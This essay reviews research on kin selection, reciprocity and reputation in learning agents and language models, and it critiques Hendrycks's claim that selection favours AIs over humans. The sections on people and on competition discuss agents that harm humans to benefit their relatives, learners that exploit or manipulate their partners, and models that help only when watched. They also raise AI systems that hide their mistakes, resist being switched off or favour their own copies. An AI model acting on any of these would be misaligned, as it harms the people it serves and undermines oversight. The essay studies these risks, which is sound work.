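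Similarity is also simpler to calculate and more stable. It depends only on the two agents, whereas relatedness changes whenever the population does. Suppose A and B match at four of six positions and the average similarity is 1/2, so their relatedness is 1/3. A company then adds many agents that are nearly identical to one another, raising the average to 0.8. The relatedness between A and B falls to (0.67 − 0.8) / 0.2, or about −2/3, although neither agent has changed. If A weighted B's reward by relatedness, it would now accept a loss of 1 to make B lose more than 1.5.

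Relatedness is the better choice for a biologist simulating evolution. It also matters to a company that copies agents in proportion to their payoffs. With a similarity of 3/4 and a c/b of 0.6, agents that followed the inclusive reward would gradually lose out to agents that didn't help.

### Rewarding the survival of genes

The inclusive reward adds up payoffs from a game. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, by Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek, instead rewards agents for the number of others alive. At each step, an agent receives 1 for itself plus, for every other living agent, the fraction of genes they share. When it dies, it receives a final reward for the copies of its genes that will exist afterwards, with later copies counting for less.

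This final reward can make self-sacrifice worthwhile. Suppose an old agent has 10 steps left to live, and its food could keep an identical young agent alive for 20 extra steps. If we ignore the discount on later steps, dying early gains 20 steps and loses 10.

In the simpler of two simulated worlds, five founders with different genes gathered food, attacked neighbours and reproduced by copying themselves. Each agent had a single gene, so any two were either identical or unrelated, and agents could see which of their neighbours were kin. Behaviour went through four stages during training:

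1. Agents learned to survive, and to attack members of other families.
2. They gathered enough food to reproduce, but family members now met more often and frequently attacked each other.
3. They learned to spare their kin, and average lifespan reached its peak.
4. Old, infertile agents let younger relatives kill them for their food without fighting back. The population grew, while average lifespan fell.

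The researchers compared these agents with others trained by a standard evolutionary algorithm, which evaluates whole policies and repeatedly shifts towards the more successful ones. When they put the two best families from each method in the same world, the families trained by the evolutionary algorithm quickly died out. The algorithm was a rather weak comparison, since its designers had not meant it for settings where several populations adapt to one another.

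In the second world, agents had 32 genes and each child received a random half from each parent, so similarity could take any of 33 values. Training improved the survival of the founders' genes. Agents also seemed to find mates by gathering in one part of the map once they were fertile.

The longer this world ran, the more the difference between similarity and relatedness would matter. As the descendants of a few founders fill the map, any two agents tend to share more genes, so the reward gives each agent more reason to help everybody. Relatedness would not rise with the number of shared genes, because it is measured against the population's average similarity, which rises too.

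The old agents gave up their lives because the reward counted their surviving relatives, so none of this shows that natural selection would produce such behaviour. A stronger test is to leave relatives out of the reward and see whether agents come to help them anyway.

### Robots that evolved to share

In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, Waibel, Floreano and Keller tested the rule on simulated versions of a real robot about four centimetres long. Eight robots searched a small arena for eight food items and pushed them to a white wall. A robot that delivered an item either kept its value, c, or gave it up so that the other seven could split a larger amount, b. With b = 3 and c = 1, for example, it could keep 1 or give each of the others 3/7.

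Each robot had a simple neural network with 33 connections, and 33 genes set their strengths. The network controlled both wheels and the decision to share. A robot's chance of passing on its genes depended only on the items it kept plus its portion of the items others shared. The paper calls this total "inclusive fitness", but the total contains no weight for relatives.

The researchers controlled relatedness by putting clones in the same group. In a group of seven clones and one unrelated robot, for instance, three-quarters of a robot's companions are its clones on average. They combined five levels of relatedness with five ratios of c to b, and ran 20 populations of 1,600 robots for 500 generations under each combination.

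Sharing became common whenever r was above c/b and rare whenever it was below. When the two were equal, about half the food was shared on average, as at the start, but populations differed widely. Chance should produce this pattern when selection favours neither sharing nor keeping.

Here the threshold was not part of the robots' reward, and they could have evolved a different one. Still, some features of the design favoured the simple form of Hamilton's rule. The experimenters fixed b and c, the effects of sharing added up, and robots competed to reproduce across the whole population, so the extra offspring of helpers did not mainly displace their relatives. The genetics were less favourable, because many mutations had large effects and some changed both foraging and sharing. In a later check, a single mutation of moderate size changed foraging performance by more than a quarter in over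 40% of the robots. The rule still predicted the outcome, although its usual derivations assume weak selection.

The review *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* describes a similar task in which robots could push small tokens alone or large ones together. Unrelated robots evolved to push the small tokens, which was best for each robot individually, while related robots cooperated to push the large ones, even though this reduced their own fitness.

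Selection can also produce robots that avoid helping. *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* evolved populations of 100 robots that foraged in pairs. Robots paired with clones evolved to help often, while those paired with unrelated partners helped even less than they did by accident when their partner was invisible. All ten simulations with unrelated partners produced good foragers that rarely helped. The experiment compared only a relatedness of 0 with a relatedness of 1, so it cannot show where the threshold lies.

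### Parents that evolved to feed their young

The robot experiments still used a fitness score to decide which robots reproduced. Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues (2024) used no such score in *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution*. They placed 2,000 agents with random neural networks on a 100-by-100 grid where plants grew. Agents lost energy over time and died when they ran out. Those with enough energy could produce a child with a slightly altered copy of their network. The agents received no reward and did not learn during their lives.

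An agent could pass 20 units of energy, the value of one plant, to a neighbour. The transfer created no energy, but it could raise overall fitness if the parent had plenty and the child was close to starving. Since a child was almost a clone of its parent, their relatedness r was close to 1, and Hamilton's rule favoured feeding whenever the child's fitness rose by more than the parent's fell.

The researchers made life harder for infants by reducing the energy they got from plants, making them fail to eat, or making them fail to move. They ran 20 simulations of 500,000 steps for each setting. They estimated the benefit of feeding by comparing how long infants lived with and without being fed.

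Where the estimated benefit was larger, agents fed others more and directed more of the food to their own children. This held even after the researchers allowed for how often parents happened to be facing their children. But the relationship was loose. Differences in benefit accounted for about 25% of the variation in the logarithm of the amount of feeding, and 12% of that in the logarithm of selectivity. The benefit estimate also has a weakness, because an infant that survives longer for some other reason has more time to be fed.

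Two further experiments tested how agents came to feed their own children. In one, parents could no longer recognise their children. In the other, children appeared at random places on the grid instead of next to their parents. Both changes weakened the link between benefit and feeding, but random birthplaces weakened it more, because a parent can't feed a child on the other side of the grid even if it can recognise it.

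These results are better evidence for kin selection than the experiments with inclusive rewards, because no one wrote relatedness into the agents' rewards. But a designer has less control over what evolves. The foraging robots, for example, could not recognise kin. Those that evolved to share did so because their companions were usually clones, and they would share just as readily with strangers. An agent trained on inclusive rewards would learn not to share with strangers if it could recognise its opponents.

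### What happens to people?

People have no artificial genes. If a designer treats a person as sharing none of an agent's genes, h is 0, and the agent won't give up even 1 unit to help that person, no matter how much the person would gain. Rosseau and colleagues expect that when resources are plentiful, agents will be indifferent to others that share none of their genes.

Indifference becomes dangerous when agents can benefit their relatives at people's expense. Suppose an agent can take 3 from a person and give 1 to another agent with a similarity of 1/2, at a loss of 0.1 to itself. Its reward rises by 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, because the person's loss doesn't reduce it. Agents with such rewards would also tend to favour one another over people.

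Relatedness weights would be worse because they can be negative. If the population's average similarity to the agent is 1/2 and a person's is 0, that person's relatedness is −1. The agent would then give up 1 unit of reward to make the person lose 3, because it would count the loss as a gain of 3. Including people in the population would lower the average, but anyone below the average would still have a negative weight.

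In *Why Are We Moral?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave language models roles in a simulated hunter-gatherer society. Some agents were to care only about themselves, some about kin, some about anyone who cared about others in return, and some about everyone. By definition, the kin-focused agents treated everybody else as a means to their own ends. Agents could hunt together, share food, rob and fight.

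Across 20 runs in four settings, agents that cared about everyone or about those who reciprocated survived most reliably, and selfish agents did badly. This suggests that caring only about kin can be a disadvantage among agents that need each other's help. Reciprocity offers less protection to people who have little to offer an AI system or cannot retaliate. The agents were told whom to care about, so the runs test which instructions help agents survive, not whether such concern would arise by itself.

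A designer could give people a string of genes that matches the agents' own. But Rosseau and colleagues plan to let genes mutate in future work, and mutations would erode the match without anyone intending it. If each gene has a 1% chance per generation of changing to a variant that no person has, expected similarity to people falls below 1/3 after 110 generations. With b = 3 and c = 1, a typical agent would then stop helping people.

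Setting the weight directly avoids this drift. *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems* (Butler and Egerstedt, 2025) does this for robots that get in each other's way. It replaces fitness with progress towards a goal, and relatedness with the importance of the other robot's task divided by the importance of the robot's own task. In one simulation, two robots had to swap places, and the one with the less important task backed away and took the longer route. *Collaborative Altruistic Safety in Coupled Multi-Agent Systems* (Butler, Tan and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to safety, so that a robot may take on extra risk to protect a neighbour whose safety matters more.

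This ratio has little to do with kinship, since it can be greater than 1 and the agents don't need to have anything in common. The agents also agree on which sacrifices are worthwhile, because they all compare gains and losses on the same scale of importance. Under the inclusive reward, by contrast, A may want to help B at C's expense while C objects.

The same ratio could apply to people. If a person's task is ten times as important as a robot's, the robot will give up 1 unit of progress whenever the person gains more than 0.1. It will also give up 9 units for the person to gain 1, which is a poor trade if the robot's progress matters to somebody else. The designer therefore has to set the robot's importance by what its work is worth to the people who depend on it, not by how similar it is to them.

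## Can artificial agents learn to reciprocate and to keep a good reputation?

An agent that weights others by their similarity to itself has no reason to help anyone unlike it. Reciprocity doesn't require similarity. An agent can return a favour to a stranger or a human and stop helping anyone who exploits it. But agents that learn by trial and error rarely discover how to reciprocate on their own.

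### Why independent learners stop helping

Suppose two agents with random policies play the repeated donation game, with b = 3, c = 1 and a continuation probability δ of 0.9. The partner helps with probability p if the agent helped in the previous round, and with probability p′ if it didn't. If the agent's own later moves don't depend on the partner's, helping lowers its payoff by 1 now and raises its expected payoff in the next round by

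0.9 × 3 × (p − p′)

An agent gains by helping only if p exceeds p′ by more than 0.37. If both probabilities are equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, only about one partner in five reciprocates this strongly. With the other four, the agent learns to defect. The partner also learns to defect, so p falls, and soon neither agent gains anything by helping.

The underlying problem is that each agent treats the other as a fixed part of its environment. It learns which actions bring the most reward given the partner's current behaviour, but does not account for how its own defection leads the partner to learn to defect.

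Language models have the same problem when trained this way. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained pairs of small language models on a 20-round Prisoner's Dilemma, rewarding each model for its own payoff. The pairs ended in mutual defection. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) found the same result with several open models in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and two games about dividing items, even though the models initially tended to cooperate. The researchers had removed the Prisoner's Dilemma's name and relabelled its actions A and B, so the models were probably not just repeating what they had read about that game.

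### Anticipating what the partner will learn

One remedy is to train an agent to consider how its behaviour will change its partner's. In 2018 Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced LOLA, a method in which an agent calculates the effect of its policy on the partner's next learning step. Pairs of LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat. However, LOLA requires information about how the partner learns, and its computation grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes it impractical for language models.

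Advantage Alignment, which Duque and colleagues published in 2025, needs much less computation. It uses the advantage, which is how much better a round turned out for a player than expected. Piche and colleagues adapted the method to language models roughly as follows.

1. Play a batch of complete games. In some of them the agent faces its current self, and in the rest an earlier saved version. Play several games from each random starting point.
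2. For every round, add up the payoffs each player received from then on, counting later payoffs for less.
3. Subtract the average of the same total in the other games with that starting point. The result is the player's estimated advantage.
4. Add up the agent's own advantages in all earlier rounds, counting recent rounds for more. Multiply the sum by a constant to get a weight.
5. Multiply the partner's advantage in the current round by this weight, and add the agent's own advantage.
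6. Make the agent's action more probable if the total is positive and less probable if it is negative.
7. Save a copy of the agent from time to time, and repeat.

The weight in step 4 works like an α that depends on how the agent has been treated. Suppose both players help half the time in the first round of the donation game, so each expects a payoff of 1. The table shows how the first round affects training in the second, counting only immediate payoffs. The discount is 0.9 per round, and the constant is chosen to make the weight 0.405 times the first-round advantage.

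| First round | Agent's payoff | Agent's advantage | Weight on partner | Gain from helping in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both help | 2 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| Only the partner helps | 3 | 2 | 0.81 | 1.43 |
| Only the agent helps | −1 | −2 | −0.81 | −3.43 |
| Both defect | 0 | −1 | −0.41 | −2.22 |

Training therefore makes the agent more likely to help after the partner has helped, and less likely to help after the partner has defected, which is tit-for-tat. The agent rewards the partner after a good round because the partner is also learning and will repeat whatever led to the reward.

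Piche and colleagues report that their agents cooperated with each other and punished greedy players. When they froze one of these agents and trained a selfish learner against it, the learner failed to exploit it and became more cooperative. By contrast, selfishly trained agents could exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model from OpenAI, because it cooperated too readily. Advantage Alignment needs both players' rewards during training, but not afterwards. Sharing these rewards is easy within one company but harder between competitors.

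### Learning from a variety of partners

Another approach changes the agents' partners instead of the learning algorithm. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents on a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against simple programs with random rules for responding to the previous round. Agents weren't told which kind of partner they had. They learned to cooperate with each other under two learning algorithms.

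Weis and colleagues explain this through extortion. To do well against random programs, an agent has to work out during the game how its partner behaves and adjust to it. But an agent that adjusts can be manipulated, and a second agent trained against it learned to extort it. When two extortionate agents then trained against each other, each pushed the other to cooperate more, and they ended up cooperating. (Two extortioners with fixed strategies, as described earlier, drive each other's payoffs to zero. These agents kept learning.)

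Two further tests support this explanation. Agents trained only against other learners ended up defecting, and so did agents told at the start who their partner was. An agent that already knows its partner doesn't need to learn from the partner's behaviour, so the partner gains less by behaving well.

An agent that can influence how its partner learns can also exploit that partner. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, used a search to find a learning rule instead of designing one by hand. The resulting agent, DUOS, uses only its own experience and payoffs. Over 50 matches of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, it led an ordinary selfish learner to cooperate in 92.9% of rounds while cooperating in only 16.4% itself. When the researchers replayed the matches with DUOS using its final policy from the start, the learner cooperated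 in only 14.1% of rounds, so the learner's cooperation depended on how DUOS's policy changed over the matches.

DUOS reached mutual cooperation with a copy of itself in 99.8% of the final rounds, partly because of how it was trained. Initially, copies of the agent made up 40% of its opponents, and in those games both copies were scored on their average payoff. That objective has the same form as the utility of *homo moralis* with κ = 0.4, since it mixes the payoff against others with the payoff when everyone uses the same rule. DUOS is therefore good evidence that an agent can learn to treat different partners differently, but weaker evidence that selfish learning alone leads to cooperation.

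Garcia Segura and colleagues found that language models can also shape each other's learning. One model learned to exploit another in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the same method helped both models coordinate in a stag hunt. A person who adapts to an assistant's habits without asking why it has them could be exploited, as the selfish learner was by DUOS.

### Rewards for returning favours

A designer can also reward reciprocity directly. For example, an agent's reward could include its partner's payoff with a weight of 1/2 if the partner helped last time and −1/2 if it refused. If helping gives the partner b = 3 and reduces the agent's own payoff by c = 1, it changes the agent's reward by 0.5 in the first case and by −2.5 in the second. Unlike a fixed weight of 1/2, this reward does not lead the agent to help a persistent defector. It also makes the agent return a favour in the last round,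 when a selfish reciprocator would defect. However, the negative weight could lead the agent to give up some of its own payoff to harm a partner in games that allow it.

An existing method called Reciprocator uses rewards tied to the partner's returns. Lee and colleagues entered it in a tournament with DUOS and other methods, and rescaled the scores in each game so that the best method got 1 and the worst 0. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Reciprocator scored only 0.16 against other methods, about the same as an ordinary selfish learner (0.15). It did much better against copies of itself, scoring 0.62 on a similar scale, while the selfish learner scored 0.03 against its own copies. Reciprocator came first in Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve, but last in the stag hunt.

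These results don't settle whether rewarding reciprocity is a good idea. The tournament's organisers also developed its overall winner. They ran Reciprocator from its released code because the formula in the original paper failed their checks.

### Learning to keep a reputation

Reputation is harder to learn than direct reciprocity, because the consequences of an act come from third parties. Suppose Ann refuses to help Ben and is immediately better off by 1 point. Ben then criticises her, and several rounds later Cara refuses to give her help worth 3 points. By then Ann has done many other things, and Cara may have heard about all of them. An algorithm that only compares Ann's acts with her later payoffs needs a lot of experience to connect her refusal with Cara's.

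*The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) describes how earlier researchers got round this difficulty. Anastassacos and colleagues (2021) gave learners public reputation labels in the donation game, but cooperation emerged only when the researchers added agents with fixed strategies or an extra reward. Vinitsky and colleagues (2023) trained agents to predict which behaviour the community would punish, so that the agents learned the norm itself. Ren and colleagues (2025) scaled each agent's reward by its reputation.

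Lin and colleagues' own method needs no extra reward. The agent watches public behaviour and builds a model of how each other agent acts and gossips. It uses the models to calculate how a small change in its own behaviour would affect the gossip about it, its reputation and the help it later receives. Ann's agent can therefore trace the loss from Cara's refusal back to Ben's criticism.

The other agents followed versions of simple standing or stern judging, two of the leading eight norms. The learner reached 99% of the payoff from full cooperation and learned both whom to help and what to say about others. Four comparison algorithms, including Ren and colleagues' method, each learned to treat every agent the same way.

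This shows that a selfish agent can learn to fit into a community that already has a working norm, but not that a population of such agents would create one. The learner also chose its gossip to increase its own payoff, so its honesty depended on whether honesty increased that payoff.

### Language models that gossip

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can sustain indirect reciprocity without further training. Their main experiment was a donation game with nine agents, in which helping reduced the donor's payoff by 1 and raised the recipient's by 5. No pair met twice, so agents could not repay favours directly. In the version with gossip, each recipient posted a public message about the donor, in a tone ranging from praise to harsh criticism.

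The researchers told some groups that the game would last exactly 36 rounds and others that it would continue indefinitely, but they stopped every game after 36 rounds. Each agent was a donor four times. In a second experiment, five agents played a Prisoner's Dilemma for ten rounds, with a new partner each time. The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Donation, no end, no gossip | Donation, no end, gossip | Donation, known end, gossip | Prisoner's Dilemma, no end, gossip | Prisoner's Dilemma, known end, gossip |
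|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o Mini** | 36 | 99 | 96 | 95 | 84 |
| **LLaMA 4 Maverick** | 0 | 94 | 54 | 17 | 0 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite** | 8 | 60 | 0 | 23 | 4 |
| **DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat** | 0 | 94 | 0 | 68 | 0 |
| **DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner** | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1 |
| **o4-mini** | 0 | 98 | 2 | 95 | 5 |
| **Kimi-K2-Instruct** | 0 | 73 | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| **Qwen3-235B-Instruct** | 0 | 69 | 0 | 49 | 0 |

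Most of the models cooperated only when, in theory, a selfish agent could benefit from cooperating. If donors know which round is last, a selfish donor refuses in that round because nobody can reward it afterwards. Refusing in the second-last round then loses nothing either, and the same argument applies back to the first round. Without gossip, no future partner learns what the donor did, so none can reward it. When the game has no known end and gossip is available, cooperation can be an equilibrium if agents discount the future by no more than a certain amount. The experiment easily met this condition.

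Zhu and colleagues classify the last four models in the table as reasoning models and conclude that these respond more to incentives, while chat models sometimes cooperate when it doesn't benefit them. This qualifies a 2025 finding by Piedrahita and colleagues that stronger reasoning makes models less cooperative. The cleanest comparison is between the two DeepSeek entries, which are the same model with and without extended reasoning. Reasoning raised cooperation from 68% to 100% in the Prisoner's Dilemma with gossip and no known end, and made almost no difference when the end was known. The difference between chat and reasoning models as groups is less clear. In the donation game with gossip and no known end, the four chat models averaged 87% and the four reasoning models 85%.

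Some of the numbers are also uncertain. The cooperation rates for Qwen3 and Gemini in that donation game had standard errors of more than 20 percentage points. The paper reports 23% cooperation for GPT-4o Mini in the donation game without gossip and with a known end, but the average reward per round is about twice what that rate would produce. The whole row is identical to the Prisoner's Dilemma row, so it is probably a copying error.

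The gossip was not always accurate. Gemini once falsely praised a donor for cooperating, and Qwen3 once falsely condemned a donor for refusing to help. Even so, the groups increasingly refused to help an agent that always defected. Most models also earned more than a pair of defectors that praised each other and lied about everyone else. Replacing the messages with a 0 or a 1 sharply reduced cooperation unless the agents were told which number meant good.

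The earlier *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) also used a donor game. Zhu and colleagues point out that its games had a finite length and gave agents central access to information about others' behaviour. Cooperation is not an equilibrium in such a game, so any cooperation that persists there could come from imitation, habit or a failure to reason backwards from the end, but not from correctly calculated self-interest.

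### Language models as judges

People may also ask language models to judge someone's behaviour. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models 43,200 short descriptions of a donor helping or refusing to help a recipient. Each description included the recipient's reputation, and the model had to decide whether the donor was good or bad.

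All but one of the models generally approved of helping someone with a good reputation and disapproved of refusing to help them. Most approved of helping people with bad reputations, but some condemned refusing to help them and others excused it. Judgements also varied with the gender and cultural background that people's names suggested, but they varied more with the situation described.

Pires and colleagues then simulated a population of 100 people who judged each other by a single norm and tended to copy whoever earned more. Helping gave the recipient five times what it took from the donor, and 1% of acts and judgements went wrong. With public reputations, cooperation depended heavily on the norm.

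| Norm | How it judges dealings with a bad recipient | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| **Stern judging** | Helping is bad, refusing is good | 96% |
| **Simple standing** | Both are good | 75% |
| **Image scoring** | Helping is good, refusing is bad | 51% |
| **Shunning** | Both are bad | 24% |

Most language models fell between image scoring and simple standing, and newer versions tended to be closer to simple standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging. Its norm produced the most cooperation, but almost none when individuals formed private opinions, because one disagreement leads to others. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was close to image scoring, produced only moderate cooperation but was less affected by private opinions.

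The researchers also tried to steer four of the models with extra instructions. When told that the goal was to maximise cooperation, all four moved towards image scoring. For a model that starts near simple standing, this instruction would reduce cooperation if reputations are public but could increase it if they are private.

These simulations assume that everybody adopts a model's judgements, and nobody has shown that people would. The models are also no longer current. Wei and colleagues tested two newer ones, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in their three-player game. Both judged much as image scoring does, even when the actions were labelled only X and Y. When they were given the common features of the leading eight, or told that the norm had to resist free riders, they more often approved of withholding help from two bad partners. They only occasionally approved of it when one partner was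 bad and the other good, the case that matters most for stable cooperation in that game.

### Care, calculation or recognition?

A language model might help in one of these games because it cares about the recipient, because it calculated that a good reputation would benefit it, or because it recognised a famous game and repeated a textbook answer. The table lists the controls that help distinguish these explanations.

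| Control | Result |
|---|---|
| **Announced or unannounced ending** | With gossip in the donation game, the four reasoning models cooperated 0–2% of the time when they knew the end and 69–100% when they didn't (Zhu and colleagues) |
| **Hidden actions** | Without gossip, the reasoning models never cooperated, even with no known end (Zhu and colleagues) |
| **Less valuable future** | Cooperation generally fell as agents discounted the future more (Zhu and colleagues) |
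| **Disguised game** | Selfish training still led to greedy play (Piche and colleagues), and judges still resembled image scoring (Wei and colleagues) |
| **Varied stories** | Judgements changed with the situation and the names (Pires and colleagues) |

The first three results fit calculation far better than care for the recipient. An agent with α = 1/2 would help in secret and in the last round, since half of the recipient's 5 is more than the 1 it gives up. However, the instructions in the gossip study told every model to be self-interested and to maximise only its own payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the instructions also said that others' welfare had no value in itself. A model that followed these instructions would not help in secret, even if it would have done so without them. The experiment therefore shows that models can calculate when a good reputation will increase their payoff,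 but not that this is their only reason for helping.

The models may also have recognised the games, since the instructions named each one and called the choices "cooperate" and "defect". The standard textbook answer for a Prisoner's Dilemma with a known end is to defect. The studies with neutral labels don't settle whether the models recognised the games, because one concerned models after selfish training and the other concerned judgements of other players.

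GPT-4o Mini's behaviour is the hardest to interpret. It cooperated 91% of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma with no known end and no gossip, even though it was instructed to be selfish. This could reflect concern for the other player, a habit of choosing the option called "cooperate", or a failure to understand the game.

Changing the payoffs would help to separate these explanations, but Zhu and colleagues kept the benefit at 5 and the cost at 1 in all their donation games. An experiment could give a model a single anonymous decision in an unfamiliar story, with no instruction to be selfish, and vary the benefit of helping while keeping the model's cost at 1.

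| Benefit to recipient | Selfish calculator | Agent with α = 1/2 | Habitual helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Refuses | Refuses | Helps |
| 1.5 | Refuses | Refuses | Helps |
| 3 | Refuses | Helps | Helps |
| 5 | Refuses | Helps | Helps |

Even this test would have a weakness, because the researcher sees the choice and a model that suspects this may help in order to make a good impression. A model could also have learned to weigh costs and benefits for others because its trainers rewarded such answers, without wanting the recipient to benefit for the recipient's own sake.

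### Where conditional help ends

Reciprocity is useful in practice because it resists exploitation. Over 100 rounds with a defector, a tit-for-tat agent loses only 1, whereas an agent with a fixed weight of 1/2 loses 100. The agents trained by Advantage Alignment and the models that gossiped about defectors had a similar defence.

But the same agents have no reason to help when the other party cannot repay them and nobody will find out. Suppose an agent does a job for someone it will never meet again, and working carefully loses the agent 1 point but gains the person 3. If there is a 50% chance that others will hear about the careful work and reward it with help worth 3 points, a selfish agent works carefully, for an expected gain of 0.5 points. If the chance drops to 20%, it does the job badly, although the person would benefit just as much from careful work.

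Some concern for the person makes this less likely but does not prevent it. If an agent has α = 0.2 and also counts the cost to whoever later helps it, it works carefully when the chance of a reward is above 1/7 but still does the job badly when the chance is zero. It needs a weight above 1/3 to work carefully with no prospect of reward, and an agent that gives everyone that much weight will also help a known exploiter in a one-off encounter.

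A designer can avoid this choice by making the weight depend on how the other party behaves. For example, the agent could give everyone a weight of 1/2 at first and lower it to zero for those who exploit the agent. Such an agent would help a stranger even when no one else would know, and would still refuse to help a cheat. But it would need to judge conduct fairly, and a person wrongly labelled a cheat would get no help unless the agent could correct the mistake.

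## Would competition among AI systems favour helping humans?

An agent that helps only in return for something will stop helping anyone who has nothing left to offer. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that humanity could end up with nothing to offer AI systems. He expects competition to shape these systems much as it shapes animals, and to favour those with little regard for people.

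### Does natural selection act on AI systems?

Hendrycks relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. These conditions don't require DNA or any intention to reproduce, and AI systems seem to meet all three. Companies adapt models to different jobs, build new models from the code and data of old ones, and copy or imitate whatever sells.

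One objection is that developers choose which systems to build, so the process is more like dog breeding than natural selection. Hendrycks replies that competition constrains their choices, because a developer who removes a harmful but profitable trait may lose the market to one who keeps it.

This reply shows that human choice doesn't prevent selection, but it doesn't show which traits will spread. As long as customers choose between systems, being useful to customers is a large part of a system's fitness. Hendrycks lists usefulness among the traits that help a system spread, along with merely appearing useful, being hard to switch off and acquiring resources. Suppose one model reports its own mistakes and another hides them. Customers who can check the work will prefer the first, but customers who can't may prefer the second because it seems to make fewer mistakes. So selection favours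 real help only to the extent that people can recognise it.

Hendrycks also defines "selfish" broadly, as behaviour that spreads a system's own information at others' expense, whatever its motives. This includes a program that takes over someone's job and an AI that makes sacrifices for other AIs but not for people. The claim that selection favours selfish AI is therefore weaker than it sounds, because it covers ordinary automation. The narrower claim that matters more here is that systems which give something up to help people will lose out to those that don't.

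### What reciprocity and kinship offer humans

Hendrycks argues that reciprocity makes sense only while what an agent gets in return is worth more than the help it gives. He thinks that once AI systems are far more capable than any person, they will gain little from working with people, just as people gain little from cooperating with ravens.

In the repeated donation game, helping is worthwhile for an AI when δb ≥ c, where δ is the chance of another round, b is the value of what humans give back, and c is what the AI gives up to help. If δ is 0.9 and c is 1, humans must return at least 1.11. But c can fall along with b. If a faster system gives up only 0.01 to do what once took 1, a return of 0.02 is enough. Hendrycks's conclusion therefore requires b to fall faster than c. That might happen, because a faster system also has more valuable things to do with its time, but he doesn't show that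 it will.

His argument about kinship reverses Hamilton's rule. He writes that kin selection happens only when the cost-benefit ratio is greater than relatedness, but the rule requires relatedness to be greater than the cost-benefit ratio. Taken literally, his version would make kin selection favour every sort of costly help to humans, because AI systems' relatedness to humans is zero and costly help always has a ratio above zero. The correct rule supports his conclusion, because a relatedness of zero can never exceed that ratio.

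His second mistake is the remark that humans are far more closely related to cows than to AI systems, and would not want AI to treat them as they treat cows. Like Washburn's fallacy, this confuses relatedness with overall similarity. A cow doesn't pass on human genes, however much DNA it shares with people, so helping cows does nothing to spread a human gene for helping. Helping humans likewise does nothing to spread an AI system's tendency to help. The relatedness that matters is zero in both cases, so the greater similarity between people and cows makes no difference.

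The same correction changes what kin selection predicts about how AI systems will treat each other. Suppose five equally common models compete, each with its own disposition towards helping. Two copies of the same model have a relatedness of 1. Copies of different models are less similar than average, so their relatedness is (0 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = −0.25. The table shows how helping affects the spread of the helper's model when b = 3 and c = 1.

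| Recipient | Relatedness | rb − c |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the same model | 1 | 2 |
| Human | 0 | −1 |
| Copy of a rival model | −0.25 | −1.75 |

Selection acts against helping humans, but it acts even more strongly against helping rival models. Help given to a human is merely lost, whereas help given to a rival also strengthens a competitor. (Rivals would be more closely related if they acquired the same disposition by training on each other's output.)

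So Hendrycks is right that kinship gives people no protection and that copies of one model may come to favour each other at people's expense. But it doesn't follow that AI systems will favour other AI systems in general. Hendrycks also argues that groups made up only of AIs would outcompete mixed groups. This holds only if humans add too little to a group to justify including them, which is the same question that arises for reciprocity.

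### Do models favour their own kind?

Experiments have found that language models can favour text written by language models over text written by people. In a 2025 study, Laurito and colleagues collected descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Each item had one description by a person and one by each of five language models. The same five models then chose between a human description and a model's. They picked GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges picked them 36% of the time.

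This could mean that models recognise and favour their own writing, or that they all favour the same style. To test this, Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed 21,828 of these choices in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*. On average, models favoured their own text over other models' text by only 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.8 to 4.6). The analysis had a 97% chance of detecting a true preference of 5 points, but could easily have missed one of 2 points.

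A 2024 study by Tan and colleagues suggests the opposite. Models answered questions using two passages, one retrieved from a collection and one written by a model. Żatuchin calculates from the results that models favoured their own passages by about 15 points. But a passage written by a model usually matches the answer that model would give without any passage, and this agreement may explain the preference. Models also favoured passages by other models in their family almost as strongly.

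According to *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026), earlier studies found that search systems similarly favour machine-written passages over human ones with the same meaning, and that some also favour machine-made images and videos. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) attributes the preference for machine-written text to its predictable wording, and notes that such text may also be more coherent and pleasant to read.

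Models seem to favour human authors when they are told who wrote a text. In the tests of literary style in *The human-authorship halo* (2025), models chose AI-written passages about half the time when the passages were unlabelled, 37% to 41% of the time when they were correctly labelled as AI-written, and 61% to 63% of the time when they were wrongly labelled as human-written. Loyalty to other AIs would have produced the opposite pattern.

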